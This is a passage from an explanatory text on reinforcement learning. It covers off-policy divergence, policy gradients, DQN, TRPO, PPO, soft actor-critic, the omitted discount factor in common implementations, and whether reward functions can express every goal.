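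Setting all the weights to zero gives the correct answer. Suppose instead that the centre's own weight starts at 10 and all the others at 1, so that the outer states have value 3 and the centre has value 12. With γ = 0.99, each outer state has a TD error of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, so its update raises the shared weight. But the shared weight counts double in the centre, so the target rises as well. With a step size of 0.01 and all seven states updated equally often, the values are about 3.9 and 13.1 after one round, and the centre reaches about 295 after a hundred rounds.

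The trouble comes from updating all states equally often. An agent that followed the policy would stay in the centre after its first step. The TD error there is 0.99 × 12 − 12 = −0.12, and repeated updates would reduce the centre's value to zero. Off-policy learning can lack these corrective updates, because the states in the data are not those that the evaluated policy would visit.

Even when an algorithm learns by following its current policy, its weights may not converge. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, studied two such on-policy methods, including V(0), which he identifies as the algorithm used in TD-Gammon. He proved that the weights may oscillate forever but can't grow without limit. His proof is for formulas that are linear in their weights, so it doesn't cover neural networks. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms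 with value iteration and function approximation* later gave an artificial problem in which many algorithms diverge even though the agent always takes the action it currently estimates to be best.

Baird proposed the residual-gradient method as a remedy. TD learning moves the estimate towards the target but doesn't account for how changing the weights also changes the target. Baird's method accounts for both effects and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared Bellman error, the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. It converges, at least to a local minimum. In a random environment, however, it needs two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state, which ordinary experience doesn't provide.

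Sutton and Barto raise a deeper objection to minimising the Bellman error with an example in which the agent sees one A, then a series of Bs, then A again. The reward is 0 after A, −1 after each B except the last, and 1 after the last B. A process with two states can produce this data, and so can one with three states, two of which both look like B. If all estimates are zero, the Bellman error is zero in the two-state process, because the rewards of 1 and −1 after B average to zero. In the three-state process, one B state always gives 1 and the other always gives −1, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. Different weights minimise the error in each process, so the agent cannot learn which weights are right from any amount of this data.

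More than two decades after Baird's example, *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still described methods that ignore the moving target as lacking theoretical support. These methods include DQN, the game-playing network mentioned earlier.

### Adjusting the policy directly

All these methods learn values and obtain the policy from them by picking the action with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in one estimate can switch the action. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, cite such jumps as a key obstacle to proving convergence. The alternative is a stochastic policy with adjustable parameters θ (theta). The agent changes θ in small steps along the policy gradient, which is the direction that raises the expected return.

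*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed how to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from experience. Its REINFORCE method makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward. The proof covers tasks with immediate rewards and episodic tasks with a single reward at the end.

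The general result for MDPs is the policy gradient theorem. Its derivation starts from the value of a state, which is the average of its action values:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Let ∇ stand for the rate of change with respect to θ. Both the policy and the action values depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇V(s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a) + Σ π(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

The action value is Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Rewards and transition probabilities belong to the environment and don't depend on θ, so only V(s′) changes:

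∇Q(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ∇V(s′)

Write g(s) for Σ ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a), the effect of changing the policy in state s alone. Then

∇V(s) = g(s) + γ E[∇V(s′)]

This is a Bellman equation with g in place of the reward. Its solution is therefore a discounted sum, just as the value is a discounted sum of rewards:

∇V(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ g(sₜ) ]

To estimate g from the actions that the agent happens to take, use the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The factor π turns the sum over actions into an average over the agent's own choices:

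∇V(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Changing the policy also changes how often the agent visits each state. Sutton and colleagues emphasise that the formula has no separate term for this effect, which would be hard to estimate without knowing P. REINFORCE replaces Q(sₜ, aₜ) with the return the agent actually received from step t onwards. The factor γᵗ remains because the objective is the return from the start. Leaving it out would give later decisions more weight than the objective does.

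In the workshop, let the probability of repairing a Worn machine be 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. Repairing is then worth 61.7 and running 57.8. The rate of change of log π is 0.5 for repairing and −0.5 for running, so

g(Worn) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 61.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 57.8 ≈ 0.99

There is no choice to make when the machine is Good, so g(Good) = 0. When the machine starts in Worn, the discounted number of visits to Worn averages 3.84, so the gradient is 3.84 × 0.99 ≈ 3.8. As a check, raising θ from 0 to 0.1 increases V(Worn) by 0.37, close to the gradient estimate of 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.38.

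### Baselines and actor-critic methods

Estimates from single decisions vary widely. In this example, a repair contributes 0.5 × 61.7 ≈ 30.8 to the estimate and a run contributes −0.5 × 57.8 ≈ −28.9. Their average, 0.99, is so small compared with the individual values that the agent needs a great many samples to estimate it. Sutton and colleagues note that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods that use value functions.

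The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. It leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The usual baseline is the value of the state, V(s). For a Worn machine this is 59.7, so repairing is about 2 better than average and running is about 2 worse. The contributions become 0.5 × 1.97 and −0.5 × (−1.97), which are both 0.99. Here the baseline removes all the variation due to the choice of action, though real returns would still vary by chance. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage of the action.

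The agent doesn't know V(s) either, but TD learning can estimate it. An actor-critic method learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). After each step it computes the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s). If V is correct, the average of this error for a given state and action equals the advantage, so the error can replace the return in the update. The actor can then learn after every step, without waiting for the end of a run. Barto, Sutton and Anderson built a system of this kind in 1983.

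An inaccurate critic can make the actor change the policy in the wrong direction. Sutton and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen if the critic's formula matches the policy's in a specific way and the agent has fitted the critic as closely as possible. Policy steps of suitably decreasing size then converge to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes that the agent completely refits the critic before every step, which is rarely practical. The resulting policy is also only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it, but a very different policy might be much better.

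### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known the current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only observations that depend on the state. Karl Johan Åström analysed this problem in 1965. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it to a wide audience in artificial intelligence with *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998).

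Suppose the workshop's owner can't see wear, and learns about earnings only much later. After each run the owner checks a test piece, which is faulty with probability 0.1 if the machine is now Good and 0.5 if it is now Worn. The machine has just come back from repair, so it is certainly Good. After one run it is Worn with probability 0.2. If the test piece is faulty, Bayes' rule raises this to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.56

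If the test piece is sound, the probability of wear falls to 0.12. Suppose the owner runs the machine again and the second test piece is faulty. The probability of wear is then 0.90 if the first piece was also faulty, but 0.68 if it was sound. Repair may be the right choice in only one of these cases, even though the latest observation is the same in both.

The latest observation is therefore no longer enough to choose the best action. The best policy depends on the whole history of observations and actions, or on a summary that contains everything relevant in it. One such summary is the belief state, the probability distribution over states given that history. The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the new observation, so beliefs have the Markov property. A POMDP is thus an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and an optimal policy assigns an action to each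 belief. But even a machine with two conditions has infinitely many possible beliefs, so a table can't list an action for each one. Updating the belief also requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't have.

An agent without memory may do better by acting randomly. For example, suppose a goal lies between two cells that look identical, with a wall at each outer end. An agent that always goes right reaches the goal from the left cell but bumps into the wall forever from the right cell. An agent that always goes left has the opposite problem. An agent that picks a direction by coin toss at each step reaches the goal from either cell in two steps on average. The theorem that some deterministic policy is optimal doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the policy can depend on the state.

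Policy gradient methods can learn such random policies directly. The derivation above still works if the policy depends on an observation instead of the state, provided the agent uses actual returns and not estimates that treat the observation as a state. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, by Baxter and Bartlett, presents a method similar to REINFORCE that estimates the gradient of the average reward from a single continuous run. The method searches only the policies that the parameters can express, so an agent without memory still can't distinguish a second faulty test piece from a first.

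## Policies become deep neural networks, from 2013

An agent that plays a video game from the screen cannot use a table of action values. Even if the screen is reduced to 84 by 84 pixels with only two shades each, an agent that looks at four screens at a time has 2²⁸²²⁴ possible inputs, a number with about 8,500 digits. A table also provides no useful values for a screen that differs by even one pixel from every screen the agent has seen.

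A neural network can replace the table, as it did in TD-Gammon. The input is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, which pass through several layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the result on, often after replacing a negative result with zero. The last layer outputs an action value or a probability for each action.

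### The deep Q-network

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained such a network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console popular in the 1980s. They called the network a deep Q-network, or DQN. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes the method as end-to-end because the network learns joystick actions from raw pixels, without hand-made descriptions of the screen.

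The program converts each screen to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and stacks the last four, so that the input shows which way things are moving. It chooses an action on every fourth frame, 15 times a second, and repeats that action in between. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink in step with the skipped frames, which made them invisible to the program, so it used every third frame for that game.

Two layers of the network detect small patterns in the image, a third combines the results in 256 units, and the output layer has one unit for each action. A single calculation therefore gives the values of all the actions. With 18 actions, the network has about 680,000 weights.

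Training reduces the squared TD error on recorded experiences. With θ for the current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them, the loss for one experience is

[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

Each update moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces this loss, with the target, r + γ max Q, held fixed. The rule is Q-learning with a network in place of the table.

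Mnih and colleagues added a replay memory, which stores the most recent million frames of experience. Each update uses 32 experiences drawn from it at random. The program can learn from the same experience many times, and successive updates no longer come from nearly identical screens. Replay also weakens a feedback loop. If the current policy usually moves left, most new data come from the left side of the screen, and training on those alone could distort the values elsewhere. Because the stored actions came from earlier versions of the policy, the learning method has to be off-policy, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the later version of DQN, reports that performance fell severely without replay.

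That later version appeared in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015). It added a target network, a separate copy of the weights (θ⁻) that stays frozen between refreshes every 10,000 updates. The 2013 program computed its targets from the latest weights.

Baird's seven-state example, in which every update also raised the target, shows how freezing the target can help. If the target stays at its starting value of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 until the weights fit it, all seven values become 11.88. The next two targets are 11.76 and 11.64, and the values keep shrinking towards the correct answer of zero. This works because eight weights can fit seven values exactly. A network trained on millions of screens can't usually fit all its targets, so freezing them makes training steadier but doesn't guarantee convergence. Mnih and colleagues nevertheless saw no divergence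 in any of their 2013 runs.

### The Atari results

The 2013 program played 10 million frames of each game, with the same network and almost the same settings for all of them. The probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and was 0.05 in the final tests. The human score is an expert player's median score after about two hours of practice on each game. The last column below uses the formula that Google Research gives for the 2015 results, which sets random play at 0 per cent and the human score at 100.

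| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human in three of the seven games. Mnih and colleagues describe its play in Beam Rider as close to human, but that seems generous because it reached only 53 per cent. They attribute the large gaps in the last three games to the need for long-term strategies. The last column averages 143 per cent, even though DQN lost to the human in four games.

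DQN had a higher average score than earlier learning programs in all seven games. Mnih and colleagues claim only six because an evolutionary method that used a hand-made object detector scored 1,720 in its best single game of Space Invaders, while DQN's best was 1,075.

The 2015 version played 49 games and reached more than 75 per cent of the human score in 29 of them. A few games took longer to master. *Learning to Play* reports that success across a standard set of 57 games came in 2020, with a method that uses a second controller to adjust how the agent learns in each game.

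### Trust regions

DQN picks the action with the largest output, so it needs a separate output for every action. That is impossible for a robot's motor, which can apply any of infinitely many forces within a range. A policy network avoids this problem by computing the policy directly. For a motor, it can output the mean of a bell curve, and the agent draws the force at random from that curve.

The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change such a network, but not how far. Changing it too much is risky because the data come from the old policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from an exact relation between two policies. The new policy's expected return equals the old policy's expected return plus the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Since there are no data from the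 new policy yet, the method averages over the old policy's states instead, which gives a "surrogate objective".

In the workshop at γ = 0.9, suppose the old policy is never to repair and the machine starts Worn. The old return is 40, and repairing once has an advantage of 10.3. Under the old policy the machine stays Worn forever, for a total of 10 discounted visits, so the surrogate for repairing with probability p is 40 + 10 × 10.3 × p. The true return grows more slowly, because the machine is Worn less often when the workshop repairs it.

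| New probability of repair | Surrogate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 47.8 |
| 0.5 | 91.4 | 59.7 |
| 1 | 142.9 | 64.4 |

The surrogate is accurate for small changes and far too optimistic for large ones. Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the error. Let d be the largest amount of probability that the new policy shifts between actions in any state, and M the largest advantage, ignoring its sign. Then

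true return ≥ surrogate − 4Mγd² / (1 − γ)²

An update that raises the right-hand side above the old return is guaranteed to improve the policy, but the guarantee is very conservative. In the workshop, the right-hand side is highest when the update raises the probability of repair from 0 to about 0.014, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.7 out of a possible 24.4. At γ = 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² makes the penalty a hundred times larger for the same advantages.

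For this reason Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, maximises the surrogate within that limit. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are the same, and about 0.02 when the probability of one of two actions rises from 50 to 60 per cent. TRPO lacks the guarantee, but in their experiments its policies still tended to improve steadily. The researchers used it to train policies that made simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and policies that played Atari games from the screen.

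### Proximal policy optimisation

TRPO has to solve a constrained problem at every update, which makes it complicated to program. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO, that builds the caution into the objective. Let ρ be the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

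min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ]

where "clip" replaces a ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and one above 1.2 with 1.2. The 0.2 on either side of 1 is the usual setting.

If an action turned out well, with an advantage of +1, and the update has already made it 1.5 times as probable as before, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The objective is the smaller of the two, 1.2. Raising the ratio further doesn't change the objective, so this experience no longer contributes to raising it. If the advantage is −1 at the same ratio, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the objective is −1.5. Lowering the ratio still increases the objective, so further training can undo a change in the wrong direction.

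Even with clipping, the ratio may pass 1.2, because the same weights compute the policy in every state and updates for other states can raise it further. The limit is also relative to the action's starting probability. Clipping removes the incentive to increase the probability beyond 0.6 for an action that starts at 0.5, and beyond 0.012 for one that starts at 0.01.

PPO uses a critic to estimate each action's advantage. It adds up the TD errors from that action onward, multiplying each by γλ once for every step of delay, where λ has much the same role as in TD(λ). The program collects a batch of experience, trains on it several times, then discards it and collects another.

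Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0 and the best result was 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, because on one task its policy ended up far worse than random play.

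On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than ACER, a method with a replay memory, but didn't usually finish with a higher score. PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18 when ranked by average score over the whole of training. When ranked by average score over the last hundred episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

PPO is probably popular as much for its simplicity as for its scores. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular on-policy algorithms. Researchers still build on PPO and TRPO in language-model training. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from TRPO's bound.

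### Soft actor-critic

PPO throws its data away after each batch, which is expensive when the experience comes from a real robot. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, combined a policy network with off-policy learning, so that old experience remains useful. They also changed the objective. The agent maximises reward and randomness together:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + τ H(sₜ) ) ]

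H(s) is the entropy of the policy in state s, defined as −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and 0.69 when it chooses between two actions with equal probability. The temperature τ (tau) sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. The added term keeps the agent exploring. Haarnoja and colleagues report that runs differing only in their random numbers gave very similar results, unlike runs of other off-policy methods.

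A single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 shows the effect of the temperature τ. At τ = 1, the best policy takes the better action only 73 per cent of the time, because its expected reward of 0.73 plus its entropy of 0.58 exceeds the total of 1 it would get by always taking that action. At τ = 0.1, it takes the better action more than 99.99 per cent of the time. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) notes that the ordinary objective returns as the temperature approaches zero. At any temperature above zero, the policy that is best under the training objective may collect less reward than another policy.

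### The factor that implementations leave out

Haarnoja and colleagues changed the objective openly. Common implementations of the policy gradient make another change that is harder to notice. They omit the factor γᵗ, which multiplies the contribution of the decision at step t in the gradient derived earlier. They still discount the rewards inside the action value Q, but they give a decision at step 500 the same weight as one at the start. At γ = 0.99, the missing factor is 0.37 at step 100 and 0.0066 at step 500.

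In *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Thomas (2014) found that several popular actor-critic methods omit γᵗ, including some that had been presented as giving unbiased estimates of the gradient. He argued that without γᵗ these methods suit a different objective, the average reward per step. He proved that they follow the gradient of that objective for some processes that never end, but left open whether they do so for tasks that end, such as most games.

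Nota and Thomas (2019) used two small examples to answer the question in their title, *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* If an update is the gradient of some objective, the objective can be pictured as a landscape and the update as its slope. A walk around any closed loop on that landscape must end at the height where it started.

In the first example, the agent makes at most two decisions. It continues past the first with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. At the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability q. The expected discounted return is γpq, so its slope is γq in the direction of p and γp in the direction of q. The second decision comes at step 1, and an update that omits its factor of γ changes the slope γp to p but leaves γq the same. With γ = 0.5, we can add up the changes these slopes imply around a square on which p and q both range from 0.25 to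 0.75. Raising p first adds 0.0625, then raising q adds 0.375, lowering p subtracts 0.1875 and lowering q subtracts 0.125. The total is 0.125, but an objective would have the same value on returning to the starting point, so the update is not the gradient of any objective.

That alone does little harm, because the update still raises both p and q, and the policy approaches the best one. In the second example, the agent makes two decisions that matter, and one parameter sets the probability p of choosing action A in both. The agent ends with the worst policy.

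| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the first decision | +1 | −1 |
| Reward at the second decision | −2 | +2 |
| Reward that follows the second decision | +100 | −100 |

Nota and Thomas set γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. Always choosing A maximises both the first reward and the total. The correct gradient is 2p(1 − p), which raises p. It comes only from the first decision, because γᵗ removes the second. Without γᵗ, the second decision adds −4p(1 − p), because B has the higher immediate reward there and the agent ignores the 100 points that come later. The sum is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so training drives the agent towards always choosing B. Its discounted return approaches −1 and its total reward approaches −99, the lowest possible values of both.

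This result depends on the shared parameter. In a tabular policy, where each state has its own parameters, leaving out γᵗ multiplies each state's part of the gradient by a positive number. Learning then speeds up in some states relative to others, but the update still points in a direction that increases the objective. A network shares its weights among all states, so counting later states more heavily can reverse the direction of the whole update.

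Although nobody trains with γ = 0, Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the error in the gradient's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. The two results are compatible because how close γ must be to 1 to make the error small depends on the task, and for any given γ someone can construct a task in which the error matters.

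Nota and Thomas also narrowed their claim in October 2026. Their original abstract stated that the update most methods approximate is not the gradient of any function. The revised version states that it need not be a gradient, and that the theorem covers the plain update summed over an episode. The theorem doesn't settle how complete algorithms such as PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic behave. On a fixed batch, PPO and TRPO maximise a surrogate that does have a gradient, and soft actor-critic draws its states from a replay memory.

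Their survey of the literature is still valid. They examined all eight policy gradient methods in the widely used library Stable Baselines, including PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic. All eight leave out the factor, and only one of the original papers mentions it. Two papers give an incorrect formula for the gradient. The soft actor-critic paper acknowledges that such methods typically don't optimise the discounted objective, but overstates Thomas's result by saying that they optimise average reward instead.

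Practitioners still have good reasons to leave γᵗ out. An Atari agent that acts 15 times a second reaches step 500 after about 33 seconds, and with γᵗ included it would learn almost nothing from the rest of the game. Thomas considered an equivalent correction, ending each run with probability 1 − γ at every step, but at γ = 0.99 this would discard about 90 per cent of a 1,000-step run. He also derived unbiased methods that keep all the data, but called them impractical and recommended them only where maximising the discounted return is imperative. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) reports that restoring γᵗ can worsen performance, and proposes a correction that reweights the states instead. Nota and Thomas write that it is still unknown why the uncorrected update works so well, especially in tasks that end.

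### Training reward and reported score

Most users of these methods don't want the discounted return. Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on discounted rewards but reported the total game score. During training, they also changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, because the games' scores differ too much in scale for one step size to suit them all. Training on these rewards favors three targets worth 10 points each over one worth 200, if the delays are the same. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that changing the rewards could hurt performance. Schulman and colleagues likewise estimated PPO's advantages with discounted rewards but scored each run of the robot tasks by its average total reward over the last hundred episodes.

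The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders, as they do for the workshop at γ = 0.5. A larger γ fixes the workshop case, but Nota and Thomas point out that similar problems arise for any γ below 1 if the task's horizon is long enough.

A reported score therefore doesn't measure how well the agent solved the problem it was trained on. In the workshop, an agent trained at γ = 0.5 could learn never to repair and earn 4 per step in the long run, while one trained at γ = 0.9 could learn to repair and earn 7.5. Someone comparing their total earnings would conclude that the first agent had learned badly, although each had found the optimal policy for its training objective.

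## What expected discounted reward can and cannot express, 1999 to 2026

Raising γ is enough to make the workshop agent repair its machine. It is harder to determine whether every goal can be expressed by some reward function and discount factor.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The scalar signal is the reward, a single number. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to 2004. Murphy notes that whether it is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

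In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the bolder proposal that an agent maximising even a simple reward, in a rich enough environment, would develop most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. To minimise its hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and 0 before the end. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Winning at Go is easy to express as a reward, so AlphaZero doesn't show that every goal can be expressed that way. Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim from Sutton's, but they also say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse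 preferences. Later proofs confirm this only in part.

### Two policies that no reward can single out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals can't be expressed by a Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step. In a concrete version of the task they used in the proof, a cleaning robot alternates between two rooms and can sweep or mop in each. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which, so two of the four deterministic policies are acceptable.

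Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Since "sweep the first room, mop the second" is optimal, sweeping must have the highest action value in the first room and mopping in the second. Since "mop the first, sweep the second" is also optimal, the same must be true of mopping in the first room and sweeping in the second. Both actions are then optimal in both rooms. Any policy that picks an optimal action in every state is optimal, so sweeping both rooms and mopping both rooms are optimal too. Changing γ or the transition probabilities doesn't prevent this.

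A weaker requirement would be that both acceptable policies beat the other two, without being equally good. This fails as well. The robot's actions don't affect where it goes next, so its return is a fixed weight times the reward in the first room plus another fixed weight times the reward in the second. Hence

return(sweep, mop) + return(mop, sweep) = return(sweep, sweep) + return(mop, mop)

and the two returns on the left can't both exceed the two on the right. If the owner objected only to mopping both rooms, the weaker requirement would be easy to meet. Paying 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping puts that policy last, although the other three are no longer tied.

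Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient way to check whether a reward exists for any list of acceptable policies. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the expected discounted number of visits times the reward. The environment and the policy determine the visits, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, then finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In small random environments, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and nearly every setting had some sets with no suitable reward. Failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples, though random sets of policies may not resemble the goals people have.

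The usual reply is to enlarge the state. If the state also records what the robot did in the previous room, a reward of 1 for doing something different makes only the two wanted patterns optimal. But this makes the decision problem larger, and Abel and colleagues point out that rewards based on the whole history become harder to learn as the history grows.

Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on what counts as a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the actions the policy takes and 0 for all others. They think a useful reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal one.

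### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues identified exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries whose prizes are histories, which are finite records of observations and actions. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory.

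| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy, if neither is better and they are not equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better | The highest earnings within a limit on expected emissions |
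| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety first, with earnings only as a tie-breaker |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed γ(t) | Cleaning the two rooms differently |

The first four axioms guarantee that every history has a utility u, and that a lottery is as good as its expected utility. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises u, but that amount may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Write t·A for the step t followed by the history A. The axiom says that

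u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, this becomes

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) u(A)

With u(t) as the reward for the step t, this is the discounted return, built up one step at a time.

The cleaning robot example violates the fifth axiom. If the robot has swept the first room, mopping the second is better than sweeping it, so the axiom requires mopping to have the higher utility on its own. If the robot has mopped the first room, sweeping the second is better, so the axiom also requires sweeping to have the higher utility.

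The theorem allows γ(t) to vary from step to step, so it covers more goals than the objective used so far, whose γ is constant. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with showing in 2019 that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference that might count as rational.

Independence is the axiom that practical goals most often violate. For example, a factory may have to keep its expected emissions at or below 10 tonnes. Plan A earns 50 and emits 10 tonnes, while plan B earns 100 and emits 12, so only A is allowed. Plan C earns nothing and emits 8 tonnes. A coin flip between A and C earns 25 and emits 9 tonnes on average, while a coin flip between B and C earns 50 and emits 10. Both are allowed, and the one with B earns more, so the preference between A and B reverses when each is mixed with C. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and conclude that constrained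 problems don't always fit their account of a goal.

They also address the objection that people's choices often violate these axioms, replying that someone with a consistent goal may still choose inconsistently. This reply protects the theorem but leaves open whether people's goals are complete and consistent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot express goals that involve incomparable values or values without a common measure. Anyone who thinks that justice and mercy are such values has a reason to reject the hypothesis, and can use the theorem to identify which axiom to dispute.

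### Risk

Suppose one policy returns 5 for certain, and another returns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious owner may prefer the first. Economists model this caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. With the square root, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

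Skalse and Abate proved that when γ is at least 0.5, no other reward function can make the return equal to a utility such as the square root of the original return. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and the square root doesn't have this form. The first 100 units of return add 10 to the square root and the next 100 add only 4.1, but a Markov reward must treat both the same because it can't depend on how much was earned earlier.

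Silver and colleagues' statement about risk therefore holds only with a larger state. If the state includes the total reward earned so far, each step's reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. In an undiscounted task that ends, these increases add up to the square root of the final total.

Penalising variance is a different kind of caution. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the penalty is more than twice the variance. They recommend enlarging the state here too, which makes this policy expressible. But a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom, and enlarging the state can't fix that. With a penalty of four times the variance,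 a certain 2 is better than a certain 1, but a half chance of 2 is worse than a half chance of 1, because the first scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the second scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An owner who noticed this reversal would probably give up the penalty rather than the axiom.

### Several objectives

A taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, and each of these objectives can have its own reward. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on such objectives only if the ranking orders them by a weighted sum of the separate returns. The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people.

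Many reasonable rules for choosing a policy are not weighted sums. Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. An owner who judges each policy by its worst score picks the third. No weighted sum with positive weights that add up to 1 would pick it, because its total is always 4 and one of the others always totals at least 5. The taxi could toss a coin before each trip to choose between the first two policies, which would average 5 on both objectives, but about half of its trips would score 0 for safety.

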